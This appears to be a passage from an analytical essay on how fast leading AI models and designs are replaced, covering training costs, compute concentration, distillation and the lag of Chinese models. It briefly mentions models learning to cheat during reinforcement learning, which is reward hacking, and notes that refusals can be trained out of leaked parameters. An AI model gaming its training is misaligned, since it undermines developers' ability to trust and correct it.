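Their argument also depends on someone making money from the better choice. It is much weaker for a flaw that would mainly harm people who never bought the model, because a company with a safer design can't charge those people for the protection.

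When nobody could have foreseen a mistake, they see nothing wrong with how the market worked. That is a reasonable way to judge a market, but a flaw in an AI system that nobody could have foreseen is just as dangerous as one that somebody ignored.

### Cars and nuclear reactors

Many industries have started with many designs and later settled on a few. William Abernathy and James Utterback described the pattern in the 1970s. At first, companies offer very different products, because nobody knows what customers want or what works best. Then one combination of features becomes the dominant design, and companies turn from inventing new kinds of product to making the accepted kind better and more cheaply.

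Steven Klepper studied several American industries in which the number of producers rose for years and then fell steeply, a pattern economists call a shakeout. More than 200 companies made cars in the United States at the peak, around 1909, and three eventually dominated. In Klepper's explanation, large producers profit more than small ones from improving their products because they can spread the cost over more units. At some point new companies can no longer enter profitably, and smaller producers leave.

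Cars also show how a design can win early. In the 1890s steam, electric and petrol engines were all serious candidates, and dozens of forms of steam car still existed in 1904. According to Arthur, petrol gained a decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam designs and large manufacturers switched to them. He cites a 1970 NASA study that found a steam car could weigh about the same as a petrol car and use no more fuel. Such engineering estimates are weak evidence about what a century of development would have produced, as he partly concedes. Electric cars came back after about a hundred years.

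AI companies bring out new models every few weeks on the same basic design, much as car makers, after their industry's dominant design appeared, brought out new models every year for decades without changing the basic layout. A rapid succession of models may therefore be a sign that the design has settled. But AI has had no clear shakeout yet. Although only three companies have held the record on Epoch's index, others in the United States and China are still training large models. Whether Klepper's mechanism will reduce the number of companies depends mainly on costs.

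Nuclear reactors are the more worrying case, because government programmes shaped the choice and the stakes included safety. Engineers in the 1950s could cool a reactor with ordinary water, heavy water, gas, liquid sodium or organic liquids. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Instead, reactors that use ordinary ("light") water took over most of the world market.

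Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the dominance of light water reactors much as Arthur would. Many engineers considered light water inferior to other technologies, but the US Navy had adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. When electricity companies started to buy reactors, light water had a long head start, and by the time other designs were ready it was too well established to displace.

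The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) gives a different explanation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American programme, tested light water and the alternatives in experiments and demonstration plants, and light water proved the most economical and reliable. After the alternatives failed in a second round of demonstrations, the commission put most of its effort into light water.

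Both accounts could be true. Light water may have won the tests partly because engineers already had years of practice with it, in which case the results were accurate but the head start still decided them. On either account, the variety of early designs did not predict what came next. American electricity companies bought that whole generation of plants between 1963 and 1975, so buyers had only a short time in which they could have chosen something else.

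The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because AI models are much easier to replace than reactors. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, so an electricity company that regrets its choice is stuck with it, while an AI company can retire a model in an afternoon. The commission's decision to concentrate its research on the winning design has a closer parallel in AI, where companies use most of their compute on the methods that already work best. An untried method then has to compete with one that has been refined for years, and it may look worse in tests than it would with equal effort.

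### A formula for the replacement rate

These cases differ in what ended the turnover. Most of the car makers disappeared, buyers of reactors had little reason to try another design, and in Arthur's model new buyers simply stop choosing the loser. It helps to separate these causes:

replacements per year = challengers × serious attempts each makes per year × chance that an attempt is adopted

For leadership turnover, a challenger is any company able to build a leading model, including the current leader, since OpenAI has often replaced its own model. A serious attempt is a release the company intends to be the best available. Adoption means the release takes first place.

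Suppose there are three challengers, each makes five serious attempts a year, and half of the attempts succeed. That gives 3 × 5 × 0.5 = 7.5 replacements a year, or about one every seven weeks. The actual record is similar, with 19 changes of leading model in about 33 months, or about seven a year. This match isn't evidence for the three inputs, which are only illustrative, since five challengers making three attempts each would fit equally well. The formula is useful for seeing what would have to change for turnover to slow, which is the number of challengers, how often they try, or how often they succeed.

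| Case | Challengers | Attempts per year | Chance of adoption | Replacements per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the present | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 weeks |
| Only one company can compete | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 months |
| Each company tries once a year | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Few attempts succeed | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| All three fall moderately | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 8 months |

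The last row is probably the most realistic. Turnover could fall by four-fifths without any single dramatic event if one competitor dropped out, releases became somewhat less frequent and the leader became somewhat harder to beat.

The terms also affect one another, so it would be a mistake to change one and hold the others fixed. If attempts become more expensive, companies may make fewer of them but put more into each. Three companies that each made two attempts a year, with a 90% chance of success, would still produce 5.4 replacements a year. But losing challengers could also reduce how often the remaining companies try, because a company with only one rival may feel less pressure to release anything.

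The rate of design turnover has to be estimated separately. The switch to reasoning models is the only large change of method since 2023, which suggests roughly 0.3 replacements a year. Three companies would produce that rate if each seriously tried one new basic method a year and each method had a one in ten chance of being adopted. The chance of adoption matters most here because it reflects everything that makes a new method unattractive, such as unsuitable chips, retraining staff and the risk of falling behind during the change.

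The companies also copy one another, so for design they count as fewer than three independent challengers.

We can now place each force that might slow turnover according to the term it would change:

| Proposed brake | Term affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rising training costs | Challengers and attempts | Fewer companies can pay, as happened with advanced chip factories, and each may train less often |
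| Concentrated compute | Challengers | Fewer, unless followers can catch up cheaply |
| Automated AI research | Attempts and chance of adoption | More attempts, because redesign becomes cheaper; a lower chance for rivals if the leader gains most |
| Switching costs | Chance of adoption | Lower, especially for new basic designs |
| Pauses and regulation | Attempts and chance of adoption | Fewer attempts during a pause; a lower chance if a regulator must approve each release |
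| Decisive advantage | Challengers | One, the leader |

Automated research could raise one term while lowering another, so its overall effect depends on the size of each change. A decisive advantage differs from the other brakes because it could remove every rival at once. Replacements could still occur under the formula, since the leader could keep improving its own systems, but nobody else could replace a design that the leader wanted to keep.

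## Rising training costs

Some people expect turnover to slow because frontier models are becoming too expensive to replace. Their argument has three steps:

1. Each new generation of frontier models costs much more to train than the one before.
2. When training is that expensive, companies train fewer models and avoid designs they haven't tried.
3. So the designs in use when costs become prohibitive will stay in use.

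Training costs have risen roughly as the argument requires. But companies spend most of their research money on experiments, not on the training runs behind their released models, and they can change much of a model's behaviour after its main training run.

### How fast costs have risen

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run, the one that produces the released model, for 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They found that this cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). If that growth continued, they calculated, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

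These figures depend on what counts as a cost. A company still has its chips when a run ends, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value the hardware loses during the run, at a rate of about 32% a year, plus electricity. If a company buys $1 billion of hardware and trains on it for three months, the hardware cost of the run is about $80 million. On this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. A company that already owns the chips would pay roughly the smaller amount for one more run, but a newcomer would have to raise something closer to the larger one. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubled the estimates on average but hardly changed the growth rate.

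OpenAI described the training run for GPT-6 Astra as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that the run cost $500 million to $1 billion, assuming it lasted 90 to 120 days and each GPU cost $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to need 400,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the training cost of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at around $500 million.

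| Model | Released | Cost of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Lost hardware value and electricity (Cottier and colleagues) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About $500 million | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $500 million to $1 billion | Assumed hourly price (Infobae) |
| A successor on 400,000 GPUs | No date | $2 billion to $4 billion | Astra's figures multiplied by four |

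The rows aren't strictly comparable. If GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, the cost of OpenAI's largest run grew by a factor of six to twelve in three and a half years. That is a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 a year, somewhat below the earlier trend.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

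Training costs can't keep growing 2.4 times a year for very long. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $80 billion in 2031. The AI industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks building compute even faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### Most of the money goes on experiments

Before a billion-dollar training run, a company tries its ideas in small models, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending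 when they went public.

The estimates for the Chinese companies are rough. One family of models, Hailuo, accounts for much of MiniMax's spending on final runs, and without it the share of MiniMax's money that went to final runs falls to about 12%. But all three companies, whose budgets ranged from $141 million to $5 billion, spent less than half of their money on final runs.

So the price of a final run doesn't limit how many attempts the richest companies make. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. That would have paid for six to twelve runs as expensive as Astra's. Anthropic evidently thought most of the money was better spent on other things.

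Small experiments are also where an untested design gets its chance. A company can try a new kind of network at a hundredth of full size for about a hundredth of the cost. The difficulty is that some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so the company also needs tests closer to full size, and those become more expensive as the final run does. The number it can afford is roughly

attempts = research budget ÷ cost of one attempt

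Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8-fold in a year, while the cost of the largest runs seems to have grown 2.4-fold or less. If its research budget grew roughly as fast as the total bill, Anthropic can afford more large tests than it could a year ago, even though each costs more.

Companies with smaller budgets have good reason to copy designs that have already worked for others. Suppose an untested design works half the time. A company that can afford five large attempts has a one in 32 chance that they all fail, but a company that can afford only one has a one in two chance of failure. The claim that high costs discourage experiment is therefore most plausible for companies trying to catch up.

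### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A better model does not always cost more to train. Each of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 probably used more training compute than the one before it, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

The new training method for reasoning models made this possible. Until about September 2024, companies typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new method, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost much less because post-training was so small. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example of a company that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the reasoning method, the company could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and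 $2 million on post-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI might have done better by applying the method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But testing a new method on a larger model takes more time and compute, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore used the method as much as it could on a smaller model. Costs restricted OpenAI's choices, but they led it to adopt a new method sooner on a cheaper model instead of keeping the old method.

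The saving was temporary because companies were increasing post-training compute very quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, so post-training would soon use about as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship would need more compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra's record run confirmed this.

As post-training grows, some flaws may become more expensive to fix. If a model learns to cheat during large-scale reinforcement learning, its developer may have to repeat much of that training. Teaching a model when to refuse a request probably takes far less compute than teaching it to solve hard problems, so refusal training should stay cheap to redo.

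### What a company can't change after the run starts

Before a main training run, engineers choose the network's type and size, the training data and the proportions of each kind, and how to divide the work among thousands of chips. The run then takes weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the network along the way and can resume from one with different data, but they usually have to start again to change the type of network.

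| Choice | When the company makes it | What a later change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Before the main run | Usually a new main run |
| Size | Before the main run | A new run for a larger model; distillation for a smaller one |
| Mix of training data | Mostly before the main run | More training to add knowledge; removing it is much harder |
| Reasoning skills | Mostly in post-training | More reinforcement learning, which can be expensive |
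| Rules and refusals | Mostly in post-training | A modest amount of further training |
| Tools and surrounding software | At any time | New code, often with no training |
| Standing instructions the model reads before each request | At any time | An edit to a text |

Changes in the lower rows can make a large difference. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes an experiment with the open-weight model GLM-5.1 on 100 programming tasks. Researchers raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5% by changing the tools, background information and feedback it received, without altering its parameters.

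Flaws that come from the main training run are harder to remove. If a model's training data includes detailed accounts of how to make a weapon, post-training can teach it to refuse questions on the subject, but much of the knowledge remains. Someone who obtains the parameters may be able to train the refusals away.

Even so, a choice that a company can't change during a run lasts only until the next main run, when the company chooses again. Companies have chosen transformers each time, and the costs of switching to another design explain that better than the cost of a single run does.

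### Expensive models that companies abandoned

Several companies have abandoned their most expensive models, which we wouldn't expect if high costs preserved designs. Meta previewed a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in April 2025 while still training it, then postponed it and never released it. Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, but Epoch AI notes that it didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. Meta has since moved to a new family of models called Muse.

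OpenAI released GPT-4.5 but withdrew it from its API within months. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The training run had apparently gone well. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much a model should gain from extra pre-training, and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as expected for its compute. OpenAI had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

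A company can't recover the money it has spent on training a model, so it should keep the model only if it is worth running. Very large models are also expensive to run, which gives companies another reason to drop them.

Google's decision to shelve Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 and move on to Gemini 4 is weaker evidence. Companies also hold models back for safety reasons or because a better one is nearly ready, so cost may have had little to do with it.

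Meta and OpenAI wrote off large investments when they abandoned particular models, and for a time they also gave up the strategy of relying on size. But they kept using transformers, so these cases don't show that companies will abandon a basic design. A company that has just written off an expensive training run might also be more cautious about its next one.

High costs don't seem to have made OpenAI stick to familiar methods, even on its most expensive training run so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets" in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but this is marketing language and names no particular change. Axios reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. This new method of supervision could also bring new flaws.

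### Falling prices and rising revenue

The cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling quickly even though the cost of the best model is rising. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) cites an Epoch report which found that the price of using AI at a given level of performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. The compute needed to train a model of fixed ability is also falling, with estimates ranging from about threefold to more than tenfold a year. Even at threefold, a model as good as GPT-4, which cost $40 million to train, would cost about $1.5 million to train three years later.

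This lets a university or small company test whether an unusual network works at a level of ability that only the richest companies could reach in 2023. It helps them much less in taking the lead, because the leading companies use the same savings to build something better. Many of the savings also come from refinements to current training methods, so an untested design may not benefit from them.

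Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its compute costs had risen 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The company made its first operating profit that quarter, nearly $1 billion. If revenue keeps growing faster than costs, rising training costs will not force Anthropic to do fewer training runs.

It may not keep growing that fast. Frontier models' share of customers' AI spending fell from 53% to 45% during August 2026, according to Ramp payments data cited in Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse*. The share has moved up and down before, so one month isn't much evidence. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that mid-tier models offer 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost. If most customers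 choose mid-tier models, fewer companies will be able to fund frontier training runs from revenue.

Anthropic has also signed contracts for about $800 billion of computing capacity. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic can't easily leave most of these contracts, and some run until 2033 or later.

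Long chip contracts may do more to keep a network design in use than the price of any single training run. If a new kind of network ran badly on the chips Anthropic has agreed to pay for, adopting it would waste much of that money. Anthropic has some protection because it uses four kinds of chip, and after early 2027 it can leave one of its largest deals, with SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice. But all four are designed mainly to multiply large tables of numbers, so a network that relied on something else, as the spiking networks do, would probably run poorly on all of them.

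### What happened in chip-making

Advanced chip manufacturing is a useful comparison because its costs have been rising for much longer. In the early 2000s, around two dozen companies could make leading-edge chips, in factories that cost a few billion dollars each. The newest factories cost about $20 billion, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to drop out, stopped developing its next generation of manufacturing technology in 2018.

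The lead in chip manufacturing changes hands much less often than in AI. Intel was ahead for many years, then ran into long delays with a new process in the late 2010s, and TSMC overtook it.

Chip manufacturing methods still kept changing. From about 2011, chip-makers replaced flat transistors (transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip) with ones that stand up from the surface. Flat transistors leaked too much current as they got smaller, so a company that kept using them would have fallen behind. Around 2019, after decades of development, chip-makers began printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Since 2022, they have been moving to transistors in which the part that controls the current surrounds the channel the current flows through.

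Cost did preserve one of the chip industry's choices, the size of its wafers, which are the silicon discs that chips are made on. Leading factories have used wafers 300 millimetres across since about 2001. The industry planned to move to 450 millimetres, which would have fitted more chips on each wafer, but gave up in the 2010s. Equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine for a few customers, and the existing factories worked well enough.

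In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj give disk drives, personal computers and aerospace as examples of other industries that have had few companies and rapid technical change. They expect AI to become highly concentrated too, because a few established companies control things that everyone else needs, including compute and private data.

AI already has about as few leading companies as chip-making does. Benaich, an investor in AI companies, called the frontier a three-company race in October 2026. The leading AI model has changed about seven times a year, while the lead in chip-making has changed about once a decade, so the number of competitors doesn't by itself determine how often the lead changes. A chip factory takes years to build and equip for a new process, whereas an AI company can train a different model on the same chips a few months later.

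### Effects on leadership and on design

Rising costs will probably slow leadership turnover mainly by driving companies out. Chip-making took nearly two decades to go from two dozen leading companies to three, but AI starts with three, and losing even one would remove a large share of the competition. The cost of a frontier run is also growing much faster than the cost of a chip factory did. How soon a company drops out will depend on whether its revenue keeps up with these costs. The evidence so far is good for Anthropic but covers only a short period.

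Rising training costs should have a smaller and less even effect on design turnover. Companies will keep changing post-training, tools and instructions, because those changes are mostly cheap. They will also change the basic design if a new one improves enough on the old one, as chip-makers did with transistors. They are least likely to make expensive changes that gain them little, as with the larger wafers, and removing a safety flaw can be such a change.

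Suppose a company finishes a $2 billion main training run and then finds a flaw that came from the training data but doesn't make the model less useful. Repeating the run would cost another $2 billion and take several months, during which rivals would move ahead. The company will probably try to suppress the flaw with post-training and wait until the next main run to address its cause.

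## Concentrated computing power and how fast laggards catch up

A company needs chips as well as money to train a frontier model, and chips are scarce. Amazon, one of the largest cloud providers, expects to fall short of its customers' demand for compute this year and next, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on AI. If a few companies hold most of the compute, the others may fall too far behind to replace them. But the others can copy the leader, which takes much less compute than making the same discoveries first.

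### Who has the compute

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), put the ratio at about ten to one in August 2026.

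The American advantage in producing AI compute is much larger, at 50 to 100 times. Chinese companies narrow the gap by getting American chips, some bought legally and others smuggled. Fist and colleagues suspect that foundries such as TSMC also make chips for Chinese firms that order through fronts in third countries. The largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours, is renting chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the trained model.

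The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, while Google owns its own. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. Those estimates were rough and are now out of date, but nobody seems to have published a better count by company.

A company that rents compute can lose it if the owner or a government changes the terms. Some of Anthropic's compute comes from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models.

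Few companies can train a model close to the frontier. In Epoch AI's scores up to May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152, and Alibaba's and Z.ai's best scored about 150. Four companies are near the top, and a larger group, mostly Chinese, is some months behind.

None of these seven companies had given up by late November 2026. Meta probably came closest when it shelved Llama 4 Behemoth, but its Muse Spark brought it back to within a few points of the record in April. A company can also drop out partially, by no longer doing its own main training runs. In AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, employees of Chinese developers said that Moonshot and Z.ai had built recent models on top of DeepSeek's open-weight ones. One described a belief at their company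 that months of experiments could still do worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. AI Proem did not verify these claims, but if they are true, fewer companies are trying out basic designs than the number of competing models suggests.

### Complementary assets

Azoulay and colleagues expect the market to stay concentrated for reasons beyond the price of a training run. They start from a 1986 theory by the economist David Teece about who profits from an invention. The inventor does well if rivals can't easily copy it, but otherwise the profit goes to whoever controls the complementary assets, the other things a company needs to make and sell the product. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner but had left the business eight years after launching it. Competitors such as General Electric already had the sales and service networks that hospitals needed.

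For AI, Azoulay and colleagues argue that patents and secrecy won't keep competitors out for long, because the ideas spread too easily. The complementary assets are harder to get. They list six:

- compute;
- the ability to serve a model to many users;
- safety and governance procedures;
- the benchmarks and other measures by which buyers compare models;
- large amounts of private training data;
- the data that users generate, which a company can use to improve its model and attract more users.

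A company with some of these advantages can use its success to gain more of them. Newcomers would then end up building applications on other companies' models, much as app developers build for Apple's and Google's phones.

Their prediction has held up well so far, since the same three companies have set every record. But two of the three, OpenAI and Anthropic, were newcomers. The technology giants that owned the compute rented it to them and invested in them. Concentrated ownership of an asset needn't prevent competition if the owners earn more by renting it out than by keeping it to themselves.

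Azoulay and colleagues also thought a "rogue" giant might keep the market open by giving its models away to hurt its rivals, and in 2024 Meta seemed to be that company. Meta has since released Muse Spark without publishing its parameters. Chinese developers have largely taken over the role, and 80,000 Hours notes that most of them let anyone download their best models.

### How followers catch up

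ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, lists several ways AI developers can benefit from following close behind others. It calls this "drafting", the term for when a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another, where there is less wind.

The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls it "adversarial distillation" when a developer extracts a rival's abilities without permission (CNAS 2026). In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report of 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and in September it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

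Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gathers evidence on how much distillation helps. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, produced training data for several smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62% against R1's 72%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA. Distillation can therefore appear to preserve most of a model's ability on one test but much less on another.

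Distillation also doesn't take much data. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

Ideas also spread, as when rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models. R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that Chinese developers' habit of publishing their methods helps them improve on one another's work faster. Employees also spread ideas by changing jobs, gossiping and occasionally stealing.

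But the leading companies read the same papers and hire from the same places as their followers, so Epoch AI doubts that the spread of ideas favours followers enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Followers also pay less for training material. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, often with automatic checks, that a model practises on. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer the same material to more buyers some months later, at much lower prices.

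Finally, a follower can use efficiency gains that others have proven. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold to tenfold a year, so a company that reaches that level seven months after the leader should need a half to a quarter as much. Six and a half months after xAI released Grok 4, for example, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute. That is an extreme case, since the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and Epoch AI thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently.

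Some doubt that distillation matters most. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a stronger model's answers gives a new reasoning model a very good start, but denies that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese developers had made genuine innovations. They probably have, but that alone wouldn't explain how they keep up. Better-funded companies also innovate, and Epoch AI sees no reason why companies with less compute should do so faster.

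Distillation and copying can bring a follower close to the leader's level, but a company needs something of its own to go past it.

### What a 16-fold advantage is worth

IFP has tried to put these effects in months. As ChinaTalk reports the estimate, it has three steps:

1. The top American developers have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
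2. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the gap that people actually measure.

Each step up in ability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so the lead should depend on how many times the leader's compute is double the follower's. Sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months works out at 3.25 months per doubling:

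lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

On this formula, distillation is worth two doublings, or as much as having four times the chips, and 80,000 Hours gives the same equivalence.

We can get a similar figure from growth rates. Suppose that each year the leader's training compute quadruples and its software becomes three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. A follower with the same software and a sixteenth of the chips would then be a little over 13 months behind. IFP may have calculated its figure another way, but this shows the kind of assumption behind it.

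The formula also shows how much the result depends on the estimate of the compute gap:

| Compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 to 1 (RAND, 2025) | 9 months | 2 months |
| 10 to 1 (Fist and colleagues) | 11 months | 4 months |
| 16 to 1 (IFP, as ChinaTalk reports it) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 100 to 1 (Fist and colleagues, if the US tightens export controls) | 22 months | 15 months |

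Several of the formula's other assumptions are questionable. One is that Chinese and American developers get equally good results from each chip, apart from copying. Another is that past growth rates will continue, which automated AI research could change. IFP's figure for distillation comes partly from experiments like those with R1, which covered only a few benchmarks and much smaller models. Epoch AI's guess of "several-fold" savings relies on the same experiments, so its agreement with IFP's figure is weaker support than it looks.

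IFP's own August report gives different numbers. Fist and colleagues put the present lead at about eight months with a tenfold advantage, and say that countering distillation could add about seven more. That implies a lead of about 15 months from a tenfold advantage, while the formula gives 11. They took the seven months from "a US industry estimate", and the industry has an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for instance, claims that closing export-control loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and such rules would hold back its competitors.

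So compute alone probably gives American companies a lead of roughly a year over Chinese ones, and copying shortens that lead by several months. The evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

### How far behind the followers are

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two measures of a lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now and the time the follower will need to get where the leader is now. Almost every published figure uses the first. The second is the one that matters for turnover, but it has to be forecast. The two are equal only if the follower covers the gap at the pace the leader did.

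Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 illustrates the difference between measuring how far behind a company is in time and in points. It scored 151.6 points when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google had first passed that level on 18 November 2025, so Moonshot was five months behind. Its model was also six points below the best one available. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap in points to nearly eight. Moonshot was still five months behind, because the date when Google passed its level hadn't changed.

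Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months and eight points. An earlier Epoch estimate put the lag at about three months. These numbers are less certain than they look, because at the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain eight points. The mismatch may arise because the record score rises in jumps.

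The seven-month lag of Chinese models since 2023 is also an average, and Epoch AI found that it ranged from four to 14 months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between the four-month lag for open-weight models and the seven-month lag for Chinese models probably comes mainly from the periods covered. ChinaTalk suggests adding two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. But if the true lag is nine months, distillation could have recovered only four of the 13 months, which is inconsistent with IFP's numbers. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular benchmarks, in which case their scores overstate how far the followers have caught up.

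Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). Each era begins when a leading company jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. They find that open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model in each new era as in the one before. This trend rests on three cases, and the researchers used their judgement to pick the models and benchmarks. It also measures only how long followers took to match the first model of each era, and the leading company may have improved on that model by then.

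Reports in late 2026 suggested that the gap was widening. According to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware), the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips.

American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers get by 90–99%. OpenAI says that testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

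Tom's Hardware relays an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow from 3–6 months to about nine if the restrictions work. This is a projection, so it is little evidence of how far Chinese models have already slipped. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points in late November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its benchmarks, which slightly lowered Chinese scores, and Fable 5.2 was an unusually large jump. If Cloutier and colleagues are right about cycles, we would also see a gap like this at the start of a new one.

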